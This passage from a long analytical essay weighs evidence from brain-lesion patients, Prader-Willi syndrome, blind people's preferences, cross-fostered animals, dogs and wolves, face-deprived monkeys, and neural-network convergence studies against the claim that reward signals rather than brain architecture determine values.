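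This supports the reply, but not quite as stated. Both patients sweated normally at a sudden loud noise, so at least one built-in response to something unpleasant worked. They lacked the ability to learn when something unpleasant was coming. A defender could reasonably count this ability as a capability, because the card game measures it without measuring what anyone values. But counting every difference in how the patients learn as a difference in capability would make the claim true by definition. The patients' responses to other people's distress are also unknown, and their response to a loud noise is poor evidence of how they would respond to a crying child.

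Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, came closer to measuring the effect of other people's welfare. They tested 28 adults with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy adults. On each trial, participants chose between two symbols, one that won points 75% of the time and one that won them 25% of the time. The points became money for the participant, money for a stranger, or nothing.

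Compared with both other groups, the adults with ventromedial damage were less accurate when playing for the stranger than when playing for nobody. They also learned less from unexpected wins for the stranger. A general difficulty with learning can't explain this, because playing for nobody required the same learning. Unlike the other groups, they learned no better for themselves than for nobody.

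These patients may have learned less for the stranger because they cared less about the stranger, in which case the difference in values came first. They reported about as much empathy as everyone else, which is weak evidence against this. A larger limitation is that they were adults. The experiment shows that ventromedial damage can weaken the effect of another person's reward on learning, but it doesn't show that children with such damage become selfish this way.

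People with psychopathy offer another possible check, because they may learn poorly from unpleasant events for a different reason. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reports that they have weaker anticipatory skin responses and are worse at learning to fear things. In the 2014 study, a reanalysis of earlier data showed that criminals with psychopathy approved of self-serving actions more often than other criminals did. Yet one of the researchers told the University of Iowa that the brains of people with psychopathy look normal on ordinary scans.

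So two groups with apparently different brains have similar problems with learning and make similar moral judgements, as the claim predicts. But doctors diagnose psychopathy partly from callous behaviour, so that group was selected partly for the values the comparison is supposed to predict. A normal scan also doesn't rule out a malfunction in the same brain area.

People with amygdala damage provide a fairer comparison, because researchers don't select them for how they treat others. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists many of the same problems with fear and anticipation in this group. If those problems were enough to make people antisocial, many people with amygdala damage should be antisocial. But *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* describes 40-year-old twin sisters with extensive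 amygdala damage on both sides of the brain who didn't meet the criteria for any psychiatric disorder. However, *The Amygdala and Politics* cites a study in which people with damage to one part of the amygdala were less generous than healthy people, especially towards those they were less close to.

Being somewhat less generous is very different from behaving as J.P. did. The amygdala damage may have come too late in childhood to have a larger effect. If it didn't, poor fear learning alone can't explain the prefrontal cases, and defenders need to specify which signal matters, perhaps the response to other people's distress, before they look at how patients behave.

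Parts of the reply are testable and some of the tests support it, so it is more than a way to rescue the claim. But nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole difference. Researchers would have to measure how well children learn from losses and from other people's distress, then compare children with prefrontal damage to children with intact brains and equal scores. If those with prefrontal damage still became more selfish, architecture would have an influence of its own. Patient 7 would be a good person to start with, because if the reply is right, she should learn normally from punishment. Anderson and colleagues do not report testing this. They suggest instead that she escaped because her injury was on the right, and the right prefrontal cortex may matter less for social behaviour in girls than in boys.

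### Prader-Willi syndrome

The influence of built-in drives on values is easier to see in Prader-Willi syndrome, because researchers can measure hunger separately from what a person comes to care about. According to *The Role of the Arcuate Nucleus in Regulating Hunger and Satiety*, this genetic condition affects between one in 10,000 and one in 21,000 newborns. It disrupts the hypothalamus, which helps control appetite. Babies with the syndrome feed poorly, but they become excessively hungry at about age four.

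*Puzzle Pieces* describes an experiment in which researchers scanned the brains of 13 people with Prader–Willi syndrome as they looked at pictures of food. After a night without eating, their brains responded much as other people's do. After a 1,200-calorie meal, the group's scans lacked the usual signs of fullness, and only half of the participants said they felt much fuller. *Hyperphagia in Prader–Willi syndrome* concludes that the overeating comes from disordered signals of hunger and fullness, not from a lack of restraint.

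Besides eating large meals, children with the syndrome seek out and hoard food, and even objects related to food, as *Calorie seeking, but not hedonic response, contributes to hyperphagia* reports. Shard theory would predict this, since a child who is always hungry is more often rewarded by finding or keeping food. Their concept of food seems largely normal. *Lack of response to disgusting food in the hypothalamus and related structures* notes that patients have adequate general knowledge about food but may eat it when it is decayed or comes from the rubbish. They are nearly the reverse of the blind people who lack colour vision but learn what colours mean to others, because they have an ordinary concept of food but value it unusually.

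Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied 210 Chinese patients in *Food responsiveness, addiction, and hyperphagia in Prader-Willi syndrome* and found that those whose appetite responded most strongly to food also had the highest risk of food addiction. This fits the idea that a stronger drive builds a stronger attachment, but both measures came from questionnaires about eating and partly cover the same behaviour.

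The drive to overeat may be a search for calories rather than greater enjoyment of food, which is how *Calorie seeking, but not hedonic response, contributes to hyperphagia* explains overeating in mice with a similar genetic change. R in the screening-off formula therefore has to include hunger and fullness, which affect how rewarding food is at a given moment, as well as the pleasure of its taste. Adding them is reasonable because we can ask how full someone feels after a meal without asking whether they hoard food.

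Prader-Willi syndrome is still an imperfect test of the whole claim. *In vivo neuroimaging evidence of hypothalamic alteration in Prader–Willi syndrome* lists intellectual disability among its features, so patients differ from other people in ability as well as hunger. Their families also often have to restrict their access to food, which gives a child good reason to hide some for later, regardless of how the hypothalamus works.

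## What blind people find attractive, and how they judge others

Some studies examine what blind people want in a partner, whom they trust and whom they avoid. These attitudes are much closer to values than blind people's knowledge of colour is.

These studies test screening off only indirectly, because blindness removes a capability. If blind people value something less than sighted people do, the difference doesn't refute screening off, because the lack of sight could explain it. If they value the same things, sight isn't necessary for those values. This would also suggest that the unusual organization of blind people's brains makes little difference, but only weakly, because the effects of that organization and of lacking sight could cancel out.

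A preference that blind and sighted people share could have three sources. It may be built in and need no sight, in which case blind people should have it whatever those around them think. Blind people may have picked it up from others, mostly through language, in which case it should follow local opinion. Or they may have learned it through touch, hearing or smell, in which case it should depend on their experience with those senses.

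### Body shape

Men in Western countries tend to be most attracted to women with a waist-to-hip ratio of about 0.70. The average Western woman has a ratio between 0.76 and 0.84, so men may have picked up the preference from films and advertising. To find out whether men need sight to develop this preference, Karremans, Frankenhuis and Arons tested 19 Dutch men, aged 27 to 72, who had been blind from birth (*Blind men prefer a low waist-to-hip ratio*).

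The researchers put two female mannequins in a van. The mannequins wore the same clothes and had similar volumes, but one had a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.70 and the other 0.84. The blind men felt both and rated their attractiveness from 1 to 10. Of 38 sighted men of similar ages, half rated the mannequins by looking and half by touch while blindfolded. The ratings below come from *Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio* (Dolan, 2010), and the effect sizes from *Blind Men Prefer the Hourglass Figure* (Saad, 2010). The effect size is the strength of the preference relative to how much the ratings varied.

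| Group | Average rating, ratio 0.70 | Average rating, ratio 0.84 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind men, by touch | about 7 | about 6.25 | 0.68 |
| Sighted men, by looking | about 8 | about 6.5 | 1.33 |
| Sighted men, blindfolded, by touch | about 7.5 | about 7 | 0.54 |

All three groups preferred the narrower waist. The blindfolded men's preference was no stronger than the blind men's, despite their decades of visual experience. This is a reason to doubt Karremans and colleagues' suggestion that visual experience may have strengthened the preference in sighted men. The men who looked may have shown a stronger preference simply because it is easier to compare two bodies by eye than by hand. The differences between the groups were also not statistically significant.

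According to Beliefnet, the researchers told the blind men to focus their hands on the waists and hips, which drew their attention to the feature that differed. The experiment therefore shows which of the two shapes the men preferred, but not how much shape matters to them when they choose a partner.

The result shows that men can acquire a preference for narrow waists without seeing women or pictures of women, but it doesn't show where the preference came from. The blind men had spent decades hearing sighted people talk about women's bodies, and many had presumably touched a partner's body. Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, since it would favour a more average waist. But Karremans and colleagues point out that blind men may know that women usually have narrower waists than men, and so may find a body more attractive when it is more clearly female.

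A built-in preference is possible too, but it would be hard to reconcile with Turner's argument that genes cannot access learned concepts. In a man born blind, genes would have to build a detector for shapes felt by hand or somehow access the learned concept of a woman's body.

Two other findings offer little support for the built-in explanation. Dolan reports that Matsigenka men in southeast Peru, who had little contact with Western media, did not prefer a ratio as low as 0.70. In *Infants Prefer Female Body Phenotypes*, Alexander, Hawkins and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 146 babies aged three to 18 months and found that the girls, rather than the boys, preferred women with an hourglass shape. Neither finding is decisive, because a built-in preference could adjust to the local food supply or emerge only at puberty. A Matsigenka man born blind would be a better test, because if he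 preferred 0.70, something other than local opinion would have to explain it.

The evidence suggests that blind people learn from others to value thinness. *Automatic pro-thin/anti-fat biases can develop without previous visual exposure to body shapes* tested 62 blind and 80 sighted women in two countries with a spoken version of the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. People are assumed to sort faster when two things they associate share a response. The blind women associated thinness with good things, and fatness with bad ones, as strongly as the sighted women did. Touch could show them which bodies are thinner, but it couldn't explain why they associate thinness with good things. The bias is also unlikely to be innate, because ideals of body size vary a lot between cultures.

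However, someone may associate thinness with good things without valuing it herself, just because she has often heard others make the association. *Body image and restrained eating in blind and sighted women* (Ashikali and Dittmar) compared 32 blind women, 21 of them blind from birth, with 60 sighted women. The blind women were more satisfied with their bodies and dieted less, and differences in how far the women had adopted the thin ideal partly accounted for this. So blind women may absorb the association fully but act on it less. Shard theory can readily explain this, since a woman who never sees herself in a mirror or a photograph has fewer occasions to be disappointed or pleased by her shape.

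### What matters in a partner

Blind men may prefer the same body shape as sighted men but care less about it. Scheller, Matorres and colleagues asked 38 blind and 56 sighted people to rate how important 33 characteristics were in a partner (*The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences*, 2021). Physical attractiveness mattered much less to blind men than to sighted men, but equally to blind and sighted women.

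The attractiveness score included whether a partner was free of physical disability, which blind men may have their own reasons not to demand. But the groups differed in the same way on the single question about good looks, so the disability item can't fully explain the difference.

In an earlier study of people blind from birth, Hasenkamp and colleagues also found that blind men cared less about attractiveness. They suggested that people adjust their demands to their own perceived "market value". If so, blind men should demand less in other respects too. They did find that blind people cared less about a partner's status and income, but Scheller and colleagues found no difference between blind and sighted people in how much they valued status, income or personality. The simpler explanation is that looks give a blind man little direct pleasure.

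That doesn't explain the women's answers. Scheller and colleagues suggest that blind women want a good-looking partner partly because of what other people will think of them. Among blind participants, 79% of women but only 42% of men believed that a partner's appearance affected how others saw them. In the whole sample, people who believed this gave attractiveness more weight. The belief may not be the cause, since people who already care about looks may be readier to believe that others do. But if Scheller and colleagues are right, a blind woman may value a partner's good looks as a way to get sighted people's approval, which is much the same reason that Marmor's blind students learned which clothes go together.

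If blind people give less weight to looks, they might give more to everything they can perceive. *A Compensatory Effect on Mate Selection?* (Sorokowska, Oleszkiewicz and Sorokowski, 2018) tested this in Poland with 78 blind and 41 sighted heterosexual people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how big a difference a potential partner's voice, skin and smell could make to them.

| Group | Voice | Feel of the skin | Smell |
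|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted men | 3.58 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Blind men | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.58 |
| Sighted women | 4.27 | 3.45 | 4.73 |
| Blind women | 4.53 | 3.95 | 4.47 |

Only the men's ratings of voice differed reliably between blind and sighted people. Scheller and colleagues likewise found that blind people cared more than sighted people about a pleasant voice, but not about a pleasant smell. Voices, like faces, carry information about a stranger's health, height and personality from a distance, and Sorokowska and colleagues think blind men learn to rely on them for this reason. Blind people also gave voices more weight when they judged strangers of their own sex, which suggests they value voices partly as a source of information about people in general.

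Learning through another sense explains this pattern best, and Martin's claim allows for such a change. If men had a built-in concern for a partner's looks that needed no sight, blind men should have cared about looks as much as sighted men did. If blind men had adopted the opinions of sighted men, they should have cared less about voices than they did. But both studies relied on what people said they wanted, not on whom they chose, and only about half the blind participants in each had been blind since birth or early childhood.

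### Race

In *Do Blind People See Race?*, the legal scholar Osagie Obasogie (2010) tested sighted people's common assumption that race means little to someone who has never seen skin colour. He interviewed 59 people who had been totally blind since birth, mostly by telephone, and a smaller group of sighted people. About 69% of the blind group were white. Most of the sighted people expected race to matter less to blind people, and one said it would be wonderful if nobody knew about race.

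Most of the blind interviewees defined race by skin colour and other visible features. More than half used voice or accent to guess a person's race, but they treated it as a clue to what the person looked like. One woman said that to her, accents meant only that the speaker had a different skin colour. A white man who had never seen anyone said that most black people look "pretty much the same".

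This could be another case of knowing what others care about without caring about it oneself. Obasogie calls this the "parrot thesis" and rejects it because race affected whom the interviewees befriended and dated. A black man described blind people at conventions who seemed interested in someone, found a way to touch the person's hair to learn their race, and then lost interest. Another interviewee had a blind white friend who broke off a relationship after learning that the woman was black. The friend said it would not have worked in the South.

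That explanation leaves some room for the parrot thesis, because a man could leave a black partner out of fear of his neighbours even if he felt no aversion himself. Another case is harder to explain by fear of other people. A white woman bought dresses at an estate sale, knowing that their dead owner had been black, and felt strange when she put them on. She was ashamed of the feeling and traced it to her upbringing. Nobody was there to disapprove of her, and she wished she didn't feel it.

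The interviewees' memories also suggest how they learned to care about race. One white woman had thought of a black friend as just another blind child until the two were told to share a bath. The friend began to cry and said that her black would "rub off". The white adults who looked after the friend had taught her this to keep her from such closeness with white children. If people were born inclined to divide others by race, even without sight, the white girl might have noticed a difference sooner, but she seems to have learned of it from someone else.

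Learning through another sense could explain some of the other answers. A handful of people said they could smell a person's race. But one of Obasogie's interviewees remembered her mother washing the kitchen counters and saying it was because black people smell. The next time the black babysitter came, the girl sniffed the counter where the babysitter's arm had rested and decided her mother was right.

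She may have smelled what she expected to smell. People judge the same odour differently depending on whether someone calls it vomit or parmesan, and *Verbally Induced Olfactory Illusions Are Not Caused by Visual Processing* found from tests of blind people that this effect doesn't depend on picturing the thing named. A preference that seems to have been learned through smell may therefore have come from other people's words.

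Obasogie found interviewees through online mailing lists and by asking blind people to suggest others. Adults are likely to remember when a relative said something shocking about race, and to forget more gradual influences. The interviews are good evidence that people can acquire racial aversions without sight, but weak evidence of how common these are. In WGBH (2013), Obasogie says blind people "aren't any more or less racist than anyone else", but the interviews didn't measure this.

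Blindness probably changes how often race affects someone's behaviour. The sociologist Asia Friedman interviewed 25 people who had been born blind or severely visually impaired or had lost their sight later. She told CNN (2015) that blind people can hold racial stereotypes but take longer to work out a person's race and are less sure of it. They usually work it out only after talking with someone for a while, so they can walk past strangers without assigning them a race. This gives a racial aversion fewer occasions to influence them or to grow. A spoken association test, like the one for body weight, could help to measure whether the aversion is also weaker when it does arise.

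### Trust, disgust and right and wrong

Voices can also prejudice listeners. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, Pisanski, Lachowicz-Tabaczek and colleagues played voices to 27 people blind from early life and 23 sighted people. Both groups judged lower voices to be more competent and trustworthy. Since men's voices are lower on average, this stereotype could favour men over women, although the result doesn't show that it does. People evidently don't need sight to form the stereotype. It may be innate, or learned from hearing voices or from what others say about them.

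Blind and sighted people also made similar choices about whom to trust with money. In *Direct reciprocity and reputation shape trust decisions*, Arioli, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) had people blind from early life and sighted people play several rounds of an audio investment game. In each round, participants decided how much to invest in a partner, who had a good or bad reputation and behaved cooperatively or selfishly. The partner's reputation and behaviour affected both groups' decisions in similar ways.

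This null result is more informative about values than most questionnaires, because participants had to make choices. But they could hear everything they needed to know for the task, so the blind participants had all the relevant information. The groups might differ more in everyday life, where people also judge strangers by their faces. The result also doesn't help distinguish between the three explanations, since blind and sighted people alike can learn whom to trust from being cheated or repaid.

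Disgust could separate them better, because smell and taste can trigger it without sight. *Enhanced Chemosensory Detection of Negative Emotions in Congenital Blindness* (Iversen, Ptito and colleagues, 2015) compared how well 14 people born blind and 14 sighted people could identify emotions from body odour. The blind group did better with negative emotions. But recognizing fear or disgust in another person is an ability, and someone may have it without being more easily disgusted themselves.

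The evidence on moral judgement has a similar limitation. *Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* (Markoulis, 1988) compared children aged six to twelve who were born blind with sighted children of the same age and social background. The blind children's moral reasoning developed more slowly overall, but their ideas about punishment and fair shares developed in the same way as the sighted children's. This uneven delay is easier to explain by ability than by a general lack of concern for right and wrong. Blind children are also somewhat late to understand false beliefs, and a child who can't yet tell what someone believed will find it hard to judge whether that person meant harm.

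## Animals raised by another species or without normal experience

People can raise two species in much the same way and see whether they come to want the same things, though nobody can give a human a dog's brain, as in Bose's thought experiment. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried this with Gua, a chimpanzee about seven months old. They raised her with their infant son Donald for nine months, treating the two as similarly as they could. At first Gua followed spoken requests better than Donald did, but she never learned to speak.

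The Kelloggs raised one chimpanzee, Gua, with one child, Donald. They had no controls and stopped long before either could show lasting preferences. Gua also matured faster than Donald and could not produce speech, so any difference in what the two wanted could have come from their different abilities.

Raising an animal among people also deprives it of contact with other members of its species. *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (Kendrick, 2002) notes that chimpanzees hand-reared for zoo "tea-parties" tended to grow up socially incompetent with other chimpanzees. Either human company or the lack of a chimpanzee mother could have caused this. A better experiment would give the animal a mother of another species while keeping its own species around it.

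### Lambs with goat mothers and kids with sheep mothers

Keith Kendrick, a neuroscientist, and John Skinner of the University of Pretoria planned such an experiment in 1992. They chose sheep and goats because mothers of both species form strong bonds with individual young, and the researchers knew how to get a mother to accept another mother's newborn. Goats fostered 21 lambs and sheep fostered 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. All the animals lived in mixed flocks, so the fostered ones could always spend time with their own species. Some also had a sibling of their own species. For comparison, the researchers kept normally raised sheep and goats in the same conditions.

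Goats usually play and groom more than sheep. Lambs fostered by goats played and groomed more than other lambs, and kids fostered by sheep did so less than other kids. But the fostered animals' calls, climbing and browsing on shrubs remained typical of their own species.

When the animals reached sexual maturity, the researchers gave them daily choices between tethered sheep and goats of both sexes. The fostered males almost always chose to socialize and mate with females of their foster mother's species. They mated with their own species mostly when they had no alternative. Having a sibling of their own species made no difference. The normally raised animals chose only their own species, although they too had known both species from birth.

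The effect on females was weaker. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that they still significantly preferred the foster species, while Kendrick describes them as choosing about equally between the two species. The researchers then moved all the fostered animals into flocks of their own species for three years. The males' preferences hardly changed. Within one to two years, the females wanted to mate only with their own species, though they kept some interest in the company of females of the foster species.

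A male goat and a male sheep, both raised by sheep, grew up to prefer sheep, which is good evidence that experience influences preference. Once we know which species mothered them, we learn little more about their preference from knowing their own species.

Nobody measured whether sheep and goats have the same abilities and built-in rewards, but this matters less here than in most cases. If goats are born finding other goats more rewarding than sheep, that should have pushed the fostered kids towards goats, but they chose sheep anyway. The animals kept their own species' behaviour in areas such as browsing, where built-in tastes are more likely to matter. A goat may like the taste of shrubs more than a sheep does, and the screening-off claim allows for that difference.

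The experiment still tests the claim over only a small range of architectures, because sheep and goats are closely related and have similar brains. Both may have a special mechanism that fixes a male's later sexual preferences on whoever mothered him, much as a chick imprints on whatever it first follows. Such a mechanism would be an important part of their architecture, but comparing two species that share it could not reveal it.

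The claim has more trouble explaining the difference between males and females. Both sexes had the same kinds of mother and lived in the same flocks, and Kendrick found no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently. The males also didn't need testosterone while growing up to form their preferences. Males castrated within two days of birth had only slightly weaker social preferences, and after a short course of testosterone they had the same mating preferences as other males. The researchers therefore think that sex hormones had already organized the male brain differently before or soon after birth.

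If males and females had equal abilities and rewards, this would be an exception to screening off. But the sexes are attracted to different animals, so their rewards differ in at least one way. Their later experiences may have differed too. Kendrick suggested to Discover that females may depend less on early experience because they form more kinds of bond during their lives, including with their own young. To test this, researchers would have to measure how rewarding each sex finds the company of mothers, mates and young.

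### Dogs and wolves raised by people

Dogs and wolves are also close relatives, but dogs have lived with people for more than 15,000 years, as *Differences in dogs’ and wolves’ human-directed greeting behaviour* notes. If breeding has changed what dogs come to value, the change should show most clearly in how they respond to people.

Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs*, compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, aged five to 18 weeks. The wolves had much more human contact. From 10 or 11 days old, about three-quarters of them had human carers around the clock and the rest had them for 12 hours a day. The carers fed them by hand and slept beside them. The dogs stayed with their mothers for about six weeks and with their littermates for about eight, and mostly met people during short routine care. Most of the dogs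 were tested before they moved in with human families.

In one test, the puppies could get food by approaching a person or an object. The odds of touching a stranger were about 30 times as high for dogs as for wolves. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so if a wolf touched the stranger in 10% of trials, a dog would have done so in about 77%. The dogs' odds were also about five times as high for a familiar person, but only about twice as high for an unfamiliar toy. A general fear of new things therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, although a stranger is larger than a toy and moves.

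Dogs and wolves did equally well at remembering where they had seen someone hide food, and at walking round a transparent cylinder to reach food instead of pushing against its side. Dogs were better at following gestures, choosing the bowl a person pointed at 78% of the time, compared with 62% for wolves. Salomons and colleagues concluded that domestication had given dogs an early skill in communicating with people.

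In *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022) reanalysed the data and disagreed. Only the older dogs, which already lived with families, followed pointing significantly better than the wolves. A puppy also had to approach an unfamiliar experimenter to make its choice, and willingness to approach a stranger predicted success about as well as species did. The apparent difference in ability may therefore have been a difference in how the animals felt about people.

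The critics accepted that the dogs were much more willing to approach strangers. The comparison may understate this difference, because Salomons and colleagues left out 12 other wolf puppies that were too nervous to test. But although the wolves had more human contact, their upbringing also differed from the dogs' in other ways. The wolves had lost their mothers in the second week of life, while the dogs had not, and some dogs had moved to new homes before the tests.

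The Wolf Science Center in Austria removes most of these differences by raising dogs and wolves the same way and keeping them in packs. *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction* (Lazzaroni, Range and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 dogs and 16 wolves there with trainers the animals knew well. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 dogs and 10 wolves from the centre. All of these animals had lived with people 24 hours a day for their first four to five months.

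| Test | Dogs | Wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Lazzaroni and colleagues: share of a 30-second petting session spent in contact | 92% | 58% |
| Lazzaroni and colleagues: approached either of two passive trainers, first test | 92% | 63% |
| Lazzaroni and colleagues: approached either of two passive trainers, second test | 77% | 44% |
| Wirobski and colleagues: share of session in contact with the person who raised them | 88% | 73% |
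| Wirobski and colleagues: share of session in contact with a familiar researcher | 69% | 32% |

The dogs sought more contact in every test, though the overall difference in the second study was not statistically significant. Both species clearly preferred the person who had raised them. So a shared upbringing seems to make wolves fond of particular people, but not as fond of people in general as dogs are. Lazzaroni and colleagues caution that the difference may instead reflect the wolves' greater interest in exploring or the dogs' greater submissiveness. Neither species preferred a trainer who had just petted them to one who had just fed them, so the test did not settle whether the animals came for food or for affection.

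### Do dogs and wolves find the same things rewarding?

Wolves and dogs with similar basic abilities and similar upbringings came to want different things, which looks like the failure of screening off that Bose expected. But this result counts against the claim only if both species find human company equally rewarding and equally frightening from the start. If dogs are born enjoying it more or fearing it less, the same hours with people will include more rewarding events for a dog than for a wolf. The difference in what they want would then arise through reinforcement signals, as it did in the patients whose prefrontal cortex was injured in infancy.

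There is some reason to think it does. Wirobski and colleagues describe a hypothesis that dogs seek human contact partly because of variants, absent in wolves, in two genes. In people, changes in these genes are associated with Williams-Beuren syndrome, which makes many of those who have it unusually friendly. In Chambers's *Dogs tune into people in ways even human-raised wolves don’t*, Clive Wynne, one of the critics of the gesture study, similarly suggests that domestication may have changed dogs' emotions more than their thinking.

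The hormone measurements give this explanation less support. Wirobski and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in the animals' urine about an hour after each session. Petting had no detectable effect on oxytocin in either the pack dogs or the wolves, and both had their highest levels after being given food without petting. If oxytocin tracked reward well, this would suggest that the two species respond similarly to human touch, and their different behaviour would be more of a problem for the claim. But oxytocin is at best a rough guide to reward, and with so few animals the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Similar behavioral but different endocrine responses to conspecific interactions* found that wolves and dogs raised alike had different hormonal responses to life in their own packs. For example, moving in step with packmates was associated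 with higher oxytocin in wolves but not in dogs.

Wirobski and colleagues then tested ten pet dogs and found that their oxytocin was higher the longer their owners petted them. Pack dogs did not show this response, so it probably depends on living with an owner. Measuring built-in rewards in adults is therefore risky, because what an adult finds rewarding partly reflects what it has learned to value.

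The same difficulty affects behavioural tests. Isernia, Wynne and colleagues (2022), in *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation*, kept ten pet dogs and six hand-reared wolves away from food and their owner or carer for at least four hours, then let them choose between the two. The wolves went to the food first in 75% of trials, while the dogs went to their owner first in 70%. But the wolves ate only three times a week and lived in enclosures, and the test measured the animals' existing preferences without showing how they had formed.

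*Relative efficacy of human social interaction and food as reinforcers* (2012) comes closer to the right measurement by testing how well brief human contact worked as a reward for shelter dogs, pet dogs and hand-reared wolves. In all three groups, most animals responded less, and more slowly, for contact than for food. But an adult's willingness to work for human contact is nearly the same thing as valuing it, so using that willingness to explain the value would be circular.

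Researchers would need to test dog and wolf pups in their first weeks, before they have had much contact with people. They could reward a pup with gentle handling whenever it went to one side of a box, and measure how quickly it came to prefer that side. They could also measure how strongly it reacts to large, unfamiliar things that are not human. They would then raise the dogs and wolves identically and compare those with similar early scores and abilities. If these wolves still grew up much warier of strangers than the dogs, architecture would have an influence of its own. If they were as friendly as the dogs, the original gap would have come from differences in how rewarding the animals found handling and how much they feared unfamiliar things. Finding matching animals may be feasible, since the wolves in Lazzaroni and colleagues' study ranged from making no contact to staying in contact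 for the whole petting session.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Researchers at Harvard raised young macaques (three, according to New Statesman) without letting them see faces. Harvard Medical School's *Face Value* reports that the people who bottle-fed, cuddled and played with the monkeys wore welding masks, and that the monkeys saw no face of any kind for the first year. They could still hear and smell other monkeys.

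Macaques normally develop patches that respond especially to faces in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain used to recognize objects. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, found no such patches in monkeys raised without seeing faces. Normally raised monkeys look at faces in preference to other things, but these monkeys did not. Areas for hands, bodies and scenes, all of which they had seen, formed in their usual places. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after they began to see faces.

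A simple explanation is that young monkeys learn to look at faces because faces come with milk, warmth and play. The deprived monkeys got those rewards without seeing faces. But they also missed the chance to become good at recognizing faces, so they differed from other monkeys in ability as well as in what they had learned to find interesting. And looking at something is weak evidence of valuing it.

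Other experiments suggest that some interest in faces is built in. *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. After seeing mainly human or monkey faces, they came to prefer the kind they had seen. Rhesus macaques, a related species, already strongly prefer their own species' faces at three months. Experience may therefore change this preference more easily in Japanese macaques than in rhesus macaques. It is unclear whether any such difference comes from built-in reward or from how the two species learn.

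The deprived monkeys also show why "architecture" in the screening-off claim has to mean how the brain is built before the relevant experience. A scan of an adult macaque's face patches would help to predict whether it likes to look at faces, but this could be only because the scan reveals whether the monkey grew up seeing faces. That information adds nothing to the prediction once upbringing is held fixed.

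Touch may also provide the necessary experience. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* found that part of the fusiform gyrus responded selectively to faces when people born blind felt 3D-printed ones. Sighted people's face area is in the same gyrus. The blind participants had presumably touched faces before the study.

An artificial network deprived of faces developed differently from the monkeys. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. It still developed a group of units that responded selectively to faces, though less exclusively than in a normally trained network, and it could tell faces apart without significant difficulty. AlexNet learned from a large collection of photographs and the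 monkeys from a year in one room, so differences in their experience, rather than in their design, could explain why they formed different concepts.

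## Neural networks of different design trained on the same data

AlexNet and the face-deprived monkeys differed in both experience and design. A researcher can give two artificial networks the same experience, as in Chan's comparison of a large transformer with a large convolutional network.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge, within a small patch, and later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as image patches or fragments of words, and lets each piece use information from other pieces at any distance. It has to learn from the data which pieces are relevant to one another. If design itself influences values, these built-in assumptions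 are a likely source of that influence.

The closest experiments each cover only part of Chan's proposal. Researchers have studied at length whether different networks form the same concepts, but studies of preferences have mostly varied the data or the starting weights and kept the design the same.

### Measuring whether two networks share concepts

A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Two networks' lists can have different lengths and no common meaning, so it makes no sense to compare them number by number. Researchers instead compare which inputs lie close together in each network. One popular measure finds each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks and averages the share they have in common:

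score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Suppose two networks process four pictures, and we look only at each picture's nearest neighbour (k = 1). Network A groups the pictures by kind of object, while network B is somewhat more sensitive to colour.

| Picture | Nearest in network A | Nearest in network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | Blue car | Red apple | 0 |
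| Blue car | Red car | Red car | 1 |
| Red apple | Green apple | Green apple | 1 |
| Green apple | Red apple | Red apple | 1 |

The score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Two networks that picked neighbours at random would score one in three on average. If we set k to 3, every picture's neighbours are all the other pictures, so any two networks score 1. A high score therefore means little unless k is small compared with the number of items.

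### Do capable networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at language, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that an image model represented as similar. Some researchers now hold a view close to Chan's sixth thesis, at least for concepts. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes architecture and training as having minimal influence on the final representation.

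Much of the criticism since then has been about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. These networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which inflates some measures of similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to score well. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which caption and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

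This correction greatly weakened the trend on measures of how the networks arrange things overall. On one such measure, the correlation between a model's language ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things they place close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

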